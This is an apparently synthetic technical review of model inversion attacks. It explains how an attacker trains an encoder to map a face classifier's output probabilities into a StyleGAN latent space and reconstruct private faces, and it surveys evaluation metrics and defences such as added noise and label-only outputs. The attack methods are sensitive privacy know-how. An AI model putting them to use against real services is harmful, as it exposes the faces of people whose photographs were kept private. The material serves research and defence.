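# Mapping classifier outputs into a generator's latent space in model inversion attacks

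## Model inversion, classifier outputs and generator latent spaces

A model inversion attack is an attempt to reconstruct private training data or inputs from a trained model's outputs or parameters. For example, a user uploads a photograph to a celebrity look-alike app, and a face classifier trained on 530 celebrities returns 530 probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.6 for one actor, 0.2 for another and close to 0 for most of the others. The user posts the scores but keeps the photograph private. An attacker enters the scores into a second neural network, prepared beforehand, which generates a face. The attack succeeds if that face resembles the user's.

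Besides posted scores, *Targeted Model Inversion* (Jeong, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes leaks from cloud services that encrypt a customer's picture but leave the prediction readable, and from doctors who share a diagnostic prediction with colleagues. People guard outputs less carefully than inputs because a row of probabilities does not look like a picture of a person.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers and the vector in the example holds only 530, so a great many images, most of them not faces, could produce nearly the same vector. The attacker has to supply the missing information from general knowledge about what faces look like. One family of attacks takes this knowledge from a pretrained image generator, a network that turns a vector of numbers, the latent code, into an image. The attacker trains an encoder once to translate the classifier's output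 into a latent code, and the generator turns that code into an image of a face.

### What the attacker can see

The usual terms for access come from companies that sell predictions over the internet. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) calls a setting white-box if the client can download the target model (the classifier under attack) and run it locally, and black-box if the client can only send inputs and read the outputs. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a harder setting, label-only access, in which the service returns only the predicted class, without a confidence score.

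In practice, these settings differ in whether the attacker can compute the gradient. A white-box attacker can calculate how any small change to the input would affect the output, and so knows how to adjust the input. A black-box attacker has to work this out by trying different inputs. A label-only attacker gets even less information from each attempt, because most small changes leave the label the same.

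Black-box outputs themselves come in several forms. A classifier first computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and then usually passes them through the softmax function to get the prediction vector $p$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax pushes most entries towards zero. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001 are nearly identical as raw inputs to a network, although the first is a hundred times larger. Taking the logarithm restores the difference, since $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the subtracted term is the same for every class. An attacker with the full probabilities can therefore recover the logits up to an additive constant. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, got better reconstructions from logits recovered this way than from the probabilities themselves.

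A face recogniser of the kind that unlocks a door works without a fixed list of classes. It extracts a feature vector from each face and stores it in a database. The standard name for this vector is a template (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024, *Face Reconstruction from Partially Leaked Facial Embeddings*). To decide whether two pictures show the same person, the system measures how close their templates are, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. This comparison doesn't need a class for each person, so the recogniser can handle people who were absent from its training data.

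### A particular photograph or a typical one

The look-alike example is instance-specific inversion, in which the attacker wants the photograph that produced one observed output. In class-representative inversion, the attacker wants a typical image of a class, such as a recognisable face for person number 212 in the training set, and may start with only the label. Yang and colleagues call these tasks data reconstruction and training class inference.

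How much harm a class-representative image does depends on what the classes are. If each class is one person, a typical image of the class already shows what that person looks like. Jeong and colleagues give chest X-rays as the opposite case, where a class such as pneumonia contains men and women of all ages, so a typical pneumonia image reveals little about any one patient. An instance-specific attack on the same classifier is meant to recover the patient's sex, age and body shape. For faces, the extra details include glasses, expression and pose.

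Both goals fit one formula. Given a target model $f$ and an output $\hat{y}$, the attacker looks for the image

$$x' = \arg\min_x \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), \hat{y}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far two outputs lie apart. For an instance-specific attack $\hat{y}$ is the observed vector. For a class-representative attack it can be a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the target class and 0 everywhere else. The formula has a weakness that follows the whole field around: it rewards an image for producing the right output, and nothing in it requires the image to look like a face.

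### From pixel search to a trained decoder

In 2014 Fredrikson and co-workers introduced the first model inversion attack, against a model that suggested doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They inferred a patient's genetic marker from the dose and the patient's other details by trying every possible value of the marker and keeping the most probable one. This method works for a feature with a handful of values but is infeasible for an image of a face with thousands of pixels.

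In their 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues turned to gradient descent to reconstruct faces. Their attack starts from a blank image and repeatedly changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in the target person. They tested it on classifiers of 40 people, trained on the AT&T face database of small black-and-white portraits. Reconstructing a face took 1.4 seconds on average for the simplest classifier, which had no hidden layers, and about 21 minutes for a network with one hidden layer. Crowd workers then tried to identify the person from five photographs, with "not present" as a sixth option. For the simplest classifier, they answered correctly 75% of the time, compared with under 20% for guessing. The two deeper networks produced fainter and blurrier faces.

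This attack needs gradients, so it needs white-box access. A black-box attacker can estimate a gradient by changing each pixel slightly in turn, but with roughly 10,000 pixels, each step takes about 20,000 queries. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that reconstructing one face this way from either of the deeper networks would take 50 to 80 days.

The pixel search failed almost entirely on the convolutional classifiers that later became standard for images. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the search's crude hand-written rules, which favour smooth or low-contrast images but do not describe faces. Their attack replaces the search with a second network, a decoder, trained to invert the classifier. The attacker collects public face images, records the classifier's prediction vector for each, and trains the decoder to reconstruct the image from that vector. The classifier and decoder together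 resemble an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it), except that the attacker controls only the second half.

In their main test on faces, Yang and colleagues attacked a model trained to recognise 530 people from the FaceScrub dataset. They trained the decoder on a different dataset, CelebA, after removing the 296 celebrities who appeared in both. The decoder still produced recognisable greyscale faces, 64 pixels on a side, of people who were not in its training data. Reconstruction quality fell badly when they trained it on photographs of aeroplanes, frogs and trucks instead. The public images therefore need to show faces, though not those of the people being reconstructed. Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with rows of randomly chosen reconstructions, which readers have to judge by eye.

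They also considered services that publish only the top few scores. A decoder trained on complete vectors produced meaningless images from these partial vectors. Training on vectors truncated in the same way fixed most of the problem, though the images lost some detail. For one person photographed from the side, the decoder produced a frontal face from the top 10 or 50 scores and a side view only from the top 100. With only one score, the decoder performs class-representative inversion.

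The decoder limits this design. It is a small stack of layers that has to learn what faces look like and what the scores mean at the same time, from the same data. When Jeong and colleagues reran the attack against a classifier of 224 × 224 colour images, a separate classifier matched about 4% of the results to the right person.

### Generators and their latent spaces

A generator does the first of those two jobs. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, draws images from random numbers while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. Once trained, the generator can draw a plausible new face from a fresh set of random numbers, called a latent code. An attacker can download such a generator, freeze it, and search for the latent code behind the classifier's output instead of searching through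 all possible images. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) introduced this generative version of model inversion and reported high success rates against deep networks, on which earlier attempts had produced unconvincing results.

Most of the encoders in later work feed StyleGAN, a two-part face generator that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. The first part, the mapping network, converts a random code $z$ of 512 numbers, from a space called Z, into another code $w$, also of 512 numbers, in a space called W. (Some attack papers also call their own encoder a "mapping network".) The second part draws the image. It starts from a fixed block of numbers and works through 18 layers, two at each resolution from 4 × 4 up to 1024 × 1024 pixels. At every layer, $w$ sets how strongly each visual feature appears.

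The generator's layers control different features of the image. Karras and colleagues generated faces using one face's latent code in some layers and another's in the rest. The coarsest layers controlled pose, face shape and glasses, the middle layers controlled smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest layers controlled mostly colour and texture.

Attack papers prefer W to Z because W is more "disentangled". *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) takes a strict definition from earlier work, in which each number in a perfectly disentangled code controls exactly one visual attribute and no other number affects that attribute. Karras and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only directions in the space along which one factor, such as age or hair length, changes while the others stay the same. Z cannot meet even the weaker definition for typical data, because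 its codes follow a fixed random distribution and must produce each kind of face as often as it appears in the training photographs. If the photographs include no long-haired men, Z has to bend so that no code produces one, and moving in a straight line through the space then no longer changes one factor at a time. W doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can straighten out much of this bending.

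Karras and colleagues measured the difference in two ways. Perceptual path length records how sharply the image changes during small steps between two codes, so a low value means smooth change. The separability score records how cleanly a flat boundary divides the codes by attributes such as male and female, and again lower is better. The fairest comparison comes from an older type of generator to which they added a mapping network, because there both spaces belong to the same model:

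| Space, in one and the same generator | Path length | Separability score |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| W | 324.5 | 6.52 |

In the full StyleGAN, W scored even better, at 234.0 and 3.79. These scores are relative, so they show that W is much less entangled than Z, but not that W is disentangled.

W turned out to be too small for reproducing real photographs. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) tried to find codes for given images in W and got no reasonable results. They succeeded after giving each of the generator's 18 layers its own code. This larger space is called W+, and each code in it has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) explains that the number of layer codes depends on the generator's resolution. The 1024-pixel generator uses 18, while *LOHO* (2021), a method for editing hairstyles in 512-pixel images,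 uses 15.

The extra room in W+ includes large regions where the generator produces something other than a face, and an encoder that maps into W+ can output a code from one of them. Abdal and colleagues found W+ codes for cats, cars and paintings in a generator trained only on human faces. The codes for faces lay about 31 units from the code of the average face, those for cats about 71 and those for paintings about 104. Karras and colleagues also took their measurements only in W, so attack papers that call W+ disentangled are extending that result to a larger space.

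### Searching for a code or learning to predict it

With a generator $G$ in place, an attacker can still search. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the general step of the leading attacks as

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \big( -\log P_T(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{prior}(w) \big)$$

Here $P_T(y \mid G(w))$ is the probability that the target model $T$ assigns to person $y$ for the generated image. The second term keeps the code in a region where the generator produces believable faces, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The attacker generates a face, checks the probability, adjusts the code and repeats. The procedure starts over for each new person.

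Without gradients, the search can take many queries. *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one black-box search guided by reinforcement learning needs nearly 120,000 queries per person. Jeong and colleagues cite a commercial service that allowed 5,000 queries a day. At that rate, a single face would take about 24 days, and the traffic might well expose the attacker.

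The alternative is to learn the translation once. Liu and colleagues, whose method is called Prediction-to-Image, train an encoder $E$ that maps a prediction vector $p$ to a code in W+, so that

$$G(E(p)) \approx x$$

where $x$ is the image that produced $p$. The training pairs come from public photographs, as they did for Yang and colleagues, but the generator behind the encoder already knows how to draw. After training, each reconstruction takes one pass through $E$ and $G$. Liu and colleagues count 0.13 million queries for attacks on 300 people, against 36 million for the reinforcement-learning search. The encoder still costs queries, then, but the attacker pays for them in advance, and additional targets add little. The two approaches also combine: Targeted Model Inversion, the method of Jeong and colleagues, predicts a code in W and then refines it by a search that no longer contacts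 the target model. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space*, apply the idea of a learned mapping to templates.

These methods borrow heavily from GAN inversion, an image-editing technique that finds the latent code of a real photograph so that an editor can change the code and regenerate the picture. The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) sorts the techniques into those that train an encoder, those that optimise a code for each image, and hybrids that start the optimisation from an encoder's output. A later survey, *Image Inversion* (2025), keeps the same division and describes encoders as fast, optimisation as more faithful, and hybrids as an attempt to combine some of both strengths.

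Despite the resemblance, one large difference is that in GAN inversion the real image is available throughout, so the software can compare the reconstruction with it and correct errors. A model inversion attacker can do this only during training, with public photographs. During the attack itself, the attacker has only a vector, and can check a reconstruction only by whether it produces a similar one. An encoder for model inversion must therefore infer from the vector what an encoder for GAN inversion can get from the image.

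### How researchers score a reconstruction

Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation classifier, trained on the same private data as the target model, assigns to the intended person. Nearly all recent papers report it, although Ho and colleagues found that many faces it counts as successes do not look like the intended person.

Feature distance compares two images by the features that the evaluation classifier computes just before its final decision. Jeong and colleagues average this distance over pairs of original and reconstructed images, and a lower average is better.

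Coverage tests whether the reconstructions capture the variety within a class, which matters for instance-specific attacks. Jeong and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Cover} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists j : Y_j \in B(X_i, \text{NND}_k(X_i))\big]$$

where $X_i$ are the features of the $N$ target images and $Y_j$ those of the reconstructions. Around each target image they draw a sphere that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour (they use $k = 1$), and coverage is the fraction of spheres with at least one reconstruction inside. An attack that draws the same typical face for every photograph of a person can score well on accuracy and will score badly here.

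Work on templates measures success by the true accept rate (TAR) at a fixed false accept rate (FAR). The tester sets the recogniser's threshold so that it wrongly accepts a chosen share of impostors, say 1%, then measures the share of reconstructions it accepts as the right person. A Type I test compares the reconstruction with the image whose template leaked, while a Type II test compares it with a different image of the same person. Type II is usually harder because a likeness that depends on the original photograph's lighting or pose no longer helps.

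## What a classifier's output vector reveals about the person

During the attack, the encoder's only input is the classifier's output vector. The classifier's task is to name the person, but real outputs contain more information than the name, as reconstructions have shown since at least 2015. A perfect classifier could return the same vector for every photograph of that person, with a 1 for the right name and 0 for everyone else. That vector would contain no information about pose, lighting, glasses or background.

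### Why small probabilities on the wrong people describe a face

The extra detail can survive because the standard training loss does not penalize it. For a photograph of person $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, which depends only on the probability of the right person. If $p_y$ is 0.98, the loss is the same however the network divides the other 0.02 among the remaining 529 people. Training pushes the network to shrink that remainder, but not to make it uninformative.

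The last layer determines how the remainder divides. In a typical classifier, the earlier layers turn the photograph into a feature vector $h$, and the last layer computes each logit as

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and offset learned for person $i$. The score rises as $h$ points more nearly in the direction of $w_i$, so a face that shares features with person $i$ gets a higher score for that person even when the top answer is someone else. The 530 logits are in effect 530 measurements of one face, each taken against a different person. That is why the vector can describe a stranger. The user of the look-alike app is not among the 530 celebrities, but "rather like these three and very unlike those two" is still a description.

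A classifier's output vector can carry information about an input beyond its class, which Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers called "dark knowledge" in 2015. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) gives a simple example with handwritten digits. Reconstructions from the logits alone kept the style and orientation of the writing, although the classifier only had to tell a 3 from an 8.

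An actor's score can reflect a likeness to the actor's training photographs as well as to the actor. If most of those photographs show glasses, glasses in a new picture may raise the score. This would explain how details unrelated to identity get into the vector. Jeong and colleagues checked their reconstructions with a separate classifier for glasses, which was right for 80.7% of them, compared with 69.8% for MIRROR, a black-box search attack.

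Details the classifier was not asked about are spread over many entries of its output vector. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether the highest final-layer logits predict such details, including the number and colour of background objects. With only the top two logits, a test for the presence of an object category scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Longer lists of top logits gave scores of 0.73 and 0.92. Yang and colleagues had already found the same pattern with faces, where the reconstruction showed a side view only when it used the top 100 scores.

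### Why different images can share one vector

An image contains far more numbers than the vector, so vast numbers of images must share each vector. Most of those images are meaningless patterns, however. At ordinary precision, 530 numbers hold about 17,000 bits, which is more than enough to give every photograph ever taken its own vector, so the difference in size does not by itself force two real photographs to share one.

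*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats a noise-free network with real-valued outputs as one-to-one, so that different inputs always produce different outputs, even if they differ only in the far decimal places. In practice, two photographs "share" a vector when the difference between their outputs is too small to survive rounding or noise, or too small for the attacker's network to use. Developers commonly create many such pairs on purpose by training the classifier on mirrored and shifted copies of each picture under the same label, which pushes the network to give all the copies nearly the same output.

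An inverter then has several candidate images for one vector. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, worked out what happens if it learns by minimising squared pixel error. The best answer is the average of all natural images that could have produced the vector $\phi_0$, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$\hat{f}(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \phi = \phi_0]$$

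"Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks" trains a network to reconstruct an image from a classifier's feature vector. The reconstruction approximates the expected pre-image, the average of the natural images that could have produced that vector. The average is sharp where those images agree and blurred where they differ, so the blur shows what the vector does not determine. Applied to AlexNet, an early classifier for the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, the method recovered colours and the rough position of objects from the last layer and even from the class probabilities.

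Retraining AlexNet's own layers to help with the reconstruction sharply reduced the error when reconstructing images from the upper layers. Training for classification had therefore discarded much of the information in the image, though the original layers still kept a good deal besides the class.

A modern generator returns one sharp candidate instead of a blurred average. *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) used a diffusion model to reconstruct faces from 40 logits for attributes such as hats and high cheekbones. A diffusion model is a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. Glasses, hats and neckties came out right more than 97% of the time. But each picture is one sample from the set of images that fit the vector, and many people could fit the same 40 attributes, so a sharp reconstruction is not evidence that the vector determined every detail in it.

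### Reconstructing photographs from ImageNet logits

The early reconstructions from logits looked distorted, and it was unclear whether the logits or the inverters were to blame. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, put the blame on the inverters and built a stronger one from BigGAN, a generator that normally draws a picture from a class label and random noise. They replaced the label with the classifier's 1,000 logits. The logits $z$ adjust every layer of the generator. In each feature channel, the generator subtracts the mean of the values and divides by their standard deviation. It then rescales and shifts each standardised value $u$ by amounts that depend on the logits:

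$$u' = \gamma(z)\,u + \beta(z)$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are small learned networks. The discriminator's score has two parts, one for whether the picture looks real and one for whether it fits the logits:

$$D(x, z) = (w_1 + W_2 z)^\top \Psi(x)$$

where $\Psi(x)$ is a vector of features of the picture. The term with $w_1$ handles realism and the term with $W_2$ handles the match. Teterwak and colleagues trained this system on the same ImageNet pictures as the classifiers, an advantage that an attacker would not normally have, and generated images of 64 × 64 pixels.

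The comparison included three classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, an Inception-V3, and a ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that people don't notice, but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial training adds such images to the training set with their correct labels, and the resulting classifier is called robust.

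The reconstructions generally preserved colour, texture and background, but not left-right orientation, exact positions, fine background details or the number of objects. For example, a picture of several hockey players could be reconstructed with a different number of players. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that orientation and position were lost because the classifiers were trained on mirrored and shifted copies of images.

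Four people then compared pairs of reconstructions with the originals, 64 images for each comparison. They judged the robust ResNet's reconstruction closer than the standard ResNet's in 76.5% of cases. The robust network's reconstructions were also closer by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, scoring 0.3138 against 0.3755 for the standard network (lower is closer). The judges were almost evenly split between the standard ResNet and Inception, 52.7% to 47.3%.

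LPIPS was less reliable for comparing inverters. It gave a slightly better score (0.3092) to a later method by Dosovitskiy and Brox, although the judges preferred the BigGAN version 87.5% of the time. Dosovitskiy and Brox's method used a training loss very similar to LPIPS, which probably improved its score.

Teterwak and colleagues tested which image features the logits don't determine by keeping the logits fixed and changing only the generator's random noise. The images varied in pose, size and position. Many were mirrored left to right, but not upside down. They took this as evidence that all these versions share one logit vector.

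Their follow-up test weakens that reading. When they fed reconstructions of correctly classified originals back into the robust classifier, it assigned the original class only 54% of the time. The figure for the standard classifier was 49.3%. Some of the variation must therefore come from the generator's errors rather than from true ambiguity in the logits.

Adding a constant to every logit of the robust network changed mainly the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructed picture. An attacker cannot recover this constant from probabilities, but at least for a robust classifier, losing it removes little of the picture's content. Multiplying all the logits by a constant had a similar effect, which suggests that the content depends on the logits' relative sizes. Reconstructions of misclassified pictures were also faithful, so the rest of the vector can still describe a picture when the top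 class is wrong.

### Why encoders take the logarithm of probabilities

If the description lies in the small entries, an encoder has to be able to tell them apart. Take a classifier with three people and two photographs of the first person, which produce these vectors:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Photograph B | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

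The classifier assigns photograph A three times as much probability of being person 2 as of being person 3, and photograph B the reverse. The straight-line distance between the two probability vectors is only 0.014. Taking natural logarithms turns each threefold ratio into a difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and the distance becomes $\sqrt{2} \times 1.10 \approx 1.55$, about 110 times as large.

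Taking the logarithm of a prediction vector makes its information easier to learn from but adds none, since anyone can reverse it. A network's first layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so it would need very large weights to react to a difference of 0.01, and training reaches such weights slowly. Jeong and colleagues take the natural logarithm of every prediction vector for this kind of reason, saying that it spreads the values out and makes their networks easier to train.

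The method depends on the service returning enough decimal places. If it rounds to two, an entry of 0.0001 becomes 0, which has no logarithm. The attacker then has to use the same small value for every entry that rounded to zero, so the differences between those entries are lost.

### Hiding the probabilities or adding noise

In one test of their encoder attack, Targeted Model Inversion, Jeong and colleagues limited the service's output to a name. They turned each name into a substitute vector by label smoothing, which gives the named class most of the probability and divides the rest evenly among the others, and then ran the attack as usual. A one-hot vector can fail with an encoder trained on full predictions. The attack still worked, though slightly less well, and stayed ahead of MIRROR on every measure except feature distance.

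With smoothed labels, two photographs assigned the same name produce identical vectors. The encoder receives nothing that distinguishes them, so anything the attack recovers comes from the name and what the generator learned about faces. For a face classifier, this is already a lot, but it provides much less information about a particular photograph. MIRROR is a weak baseline for coverage, at only 6.1% compared with 20.7% for Targeted Model Inversion with full probabilities.

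In the other test, the service added random noise to the probabilities but left the top answer, the person's name, unchanged. Feature distance worsened by 21.1%, and coverage fell by 81.6% to about 4%, so the attack lost most of its ability to reproduce the variety among photographs of one person. The instance detail must therefore be mainly in the exact sizes of the probabilities, which the noise changed.

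Small entries are distorted most, and taking the logarithm magnifies the distortion. Adding 0.001 to a probability of 0.98 changes its logarithm by about 0.001. Adding the same amount to a probability of 0.0001 changes its logarithm by 2.4, more than the whole difference between photographs A and B.

Noise is still a limited defence because, as Jeong and colleagues point out, an attacker can ignore the noisy numbers, keep only the predicted name and run the label-only attack. The service then protects the glasses and pose in a particular photograph better than it protects the person's typical appearance.

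### Does less information mean less leakage?

Both tests fit the premise that the less information an output holds about the image, the less an attacker can recover. The premise holds well in an example small enough for exact calculation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* passed black-and-white patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which can take only 512 forms, through small networks and added noise to the outputs. The rank correlation between the information left in each output and the quality of the reconstruction was 0.97 for the best possible decoder, 0.90 for a linear decoder with a small neural network added, and 0.85 for a purely linear one. A real encoder is also a restricted decoder, so what it recovers depends partly on its design as well as on what the vector contains.

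The premise is harder to test for full-sized images. Four works from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, but none tests an encoder that maps a classifier's final output to a latent code. One uses trained decoders and a GAN-based attack on early-layer features, and the other three use search attacks.

#### A lower limit on pixel error

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, proved a limit that applies to every attack, whatever its design. They start from the expected pre-image. Even an attacker who knows exactly how likely each image is can do no better, in squared error, than guess the average of the candidates, and the remaining error is the spread of the candidates around that average. The conditional entropy $H(x \mid z)$ measures how uncertain the image $x$ remains once the attacker has the features $z$. For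 an image of $d$ values, the smallest possible mean squared error $\xi$ satisfies

$$\xi \ge \frac{1}{2\pi e} \exp\!\left(\frac{2H(x \mid z)}{d}\right)$$

More remaining uncertainty therefore guarantees a larger error. Xia and colleagues applied this to services that run the first few layers of a network on the user's device and send the resulting features to a server. They trained the networks to raise an estimate of the entropy, on top of seven existing defences. On FaceScrub, the average error of a trained decoder rose by 48.2% for training images and 40.1% for new ones, with no loss of classification accuracy.

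The attacked features came from the first two convolutional layers, which retain far more of the image than a prediction vector does. The guarantee also only sets a minimum pixel error, which does not by itself keep an identity private. A mirrored portrait can have a large pixel error and still show exactly who the person is, and Teterwak and colleagues found that logits tend not to determine whether an image is mirrored.

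#### Outputs that stay the same for nearby images

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, make the output less sensitive to the image. Their service adds random noise to many copies of a submitted picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A known theorem then certifies a radius around the picture within which the label stays the same:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p}_B)\right)$$

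Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\underline{p}_A$ is a lower bound on the share of copies that get the winning label, $\overline{p}_B$ is an upper bound on the share that get any one other label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An attacker who sees the label may try to guess which of two images within that radius produced it. If the certificate fails with probability at most $\alpha$, the guess is right with probability at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}$.

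The label-only search of Kahla and colleagues makes small changes to a generated face and checks whether the label changes. Adding noise cut this attack's success from 73% to 4% at the highest noise level. At a lower level, the attack's success was 21% and the classifier kept 98.4% accuracy. Two other defenses did much worse. Randomly replacing some labels left attack success at 71% with 95.4% classifier accuracy, and DP-SGD, a training method that limits the influence of each training record, left it at 44% with 97.3% accuracy.

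This defence removes the label changes that guide the search. An encoder doesn't need them, because it takes one output and makes no further queries. The certified radius is tiny compared with the difference between two faces. With 100 noisy copies, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the formula can certify a radius of at most about 0.17. Changing every value in a 64 × 64 colour image by 0.1 moves the image about 11 units.

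Jin and colleagues found that their defence can only partly prevent model distillation, in which someone trains a copy of the classifier on many of its answers, and only by making the classifier less accurate. This limitation matters more for encoders because, like the copy, they learn a general relation from many pairs of images and outputs. The defence would hide the probabilities, but the experiment on smoothed labels suggests that an encoder could still reconstruct a typical face from the name.

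#### The case against information dependency

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) dispute the premise in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*. They present three experiments on white-box searches that reconstruct a typical face for each person in the training set.

Some defences try to lower HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between the training images and the network's internal features. The defence TL-DMI cut attack accuracy from 88.2% to 19.0% but left HSIC almost unchanged. When Torp and colleagues adjusted another defence, BiDO, until HSIC fell from about 74 to below 10 in three of the four places they measured, attack accuracy was still 81.5%.

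This is stronger evidence against HSIC than against the premise. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layers that feed it, yet HSIC rose from 9.3 and was still 71.8 in the fourth and last place, so it does not measure the amount of information.

The second experiment used shuffled training labels, so the network had to memorise an arbitrary label for each picture. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set, but the reconstructions failed. The average distance between reconstructed and real faces, measured by the face recogniser FaceNet, rose from 0.768 to 1.249. Memorising a training set therefore does not by itself make it recoverable.

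The third experiment deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each training image before training. Attack accuracy was still 59.2%, close to the 63.4% for an ordinary network of about the same classification accuracy. A few pixels are evidently enough to identify a person, and the attacker's generator fills in the rest of the face from what it learned about faces in general.

Torp and colleagues propose an alternative explanation, that an attack's success depends on the kind of features the network uses. Robust features are patterns that people can also see, such as the shape of a nose. Non-robust features also predict the right person, but people can't see them and tiny changes to the image destroy them. When Torp and colleagues trained networks to favour non-robust features, attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%. They assigned networks at random to this training or to ordinary training, so the result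 is good evidence of a causal effect. However, adversarial examples fool the resulting classifiers more easily.

#### A trade-off between privacy and robustness

At first this account covered only three defences, and others appeared to protect privacy without making the network less robust. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, suspected that these others appeared private only because the standard attack was failing on them. They changed its loss function and made its steps ten times as large. Attack accuracy on FaceScrub rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against the NegLS defence and from 40.1% to 87.3% against Trap-MID. It stayed at 5.8% against networks trained to favour non-robust features.

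They also scored the same reconstructions with an adversarially trained classifier, because the usual evaluation classifier may itself rely on non-robust features and so overlook a visible likeness. They fitted a formula for predicting leakage from robustness using only the undefended network and the three original defences. With both changes, the formula explained 74% of the variation in leakage among the other defences and training methods, up from 60%.

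The weakest point is adversarial training itself. If robust features cause leakage, adversarially trained networks should leak more than ordinary ones. Whether they do depends on the measure, as these results for the unmodified attack on FaceScrub show:

| Target model | Attack accuracy, usual evaluator | Attack accuracy, robust evaluator | FaceNet distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
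| Adversarial training, milder | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The ordinary network ranks first for leakage under the usual evaluator, in the middle by FaceNet distance, and last under the robust evaluator. Each evaluator may give higher scores to reconstructions built from the kind of features it uses, and Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluator's ranking as the truth. Human ratings would help determine which ranking is right.

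Smith and colleagues suggest that robust networks leak more because their gradients trace visible parts of the face, such as the eyes and nose, and so guide the search. That explanation cannot apply directly to an encoder attack, which gets no gradients from the target model. The closest evidence is the ImageNet comparison by Teterwak and colleagues, whose inverter used only the logits. It still reconstructed images more faithfully from the robust network's logits, so in that case the visible detail was easier to recover from the output itself. The comparison used objects instead of faces and had only four judges.

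## Encoders trained by comparing images: Prediction-to-Image

Prediction-to-Image, a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues, uses a classifier's output probabilities to generate images of the people in its private training set. The attacker has black-box access to the target model, sees complete prediction vectors, and has a large collection of public face photographs, none of which shows anyone from the private set. The attack targets a label, such as person number 212, so it is a class-representative inversion.

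During training, the encoder $E$ maps the prediction vector $p$ of a public photograph $x$ to a latent code, the frozen generator $G$ generates a face from that code, and several losses measure how much the face differs from $x$. No loss uses a correct latent code, because none is known for a real photograph. The gradients pass through the generator and the encoder, which are both on the attacker's computer, and stop at $p$. The target model only has to supply $p$, so black-box access is enough.

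### From a prediction vector to a latent code

The encoder works in four steps:

1. A linear layer mixes the logarithms of the probabilities, and several deconvolution layers, which turn a small grid of numbers into a larger one, enlarge the result. The output, $f_E$, is a grid the size of a photograph.
2. A ResNet, a standard type of image-recognition network, processes this grid in four blocks.
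3. The encoder shrinks each block's output by averaging neighbouring positions, then joins the four results into one row of 8,640 numbers.
4. Eighteen linear layers work side by side on that row. Each produces 512 numbers, the code for one layer of StyleGAN, and together they make an 18 × 512 code in W+.

The figure of 8,640 is consistent with an ordinary ResNet, whose four blocks output 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, or 960 in total. Averaging each channel down to a 3 × 3 grid gives 960 × 9 = 8,640 numbers. Each of the 18 linear layers then needs about 4.4 million weights, or roughly 80 million in all.

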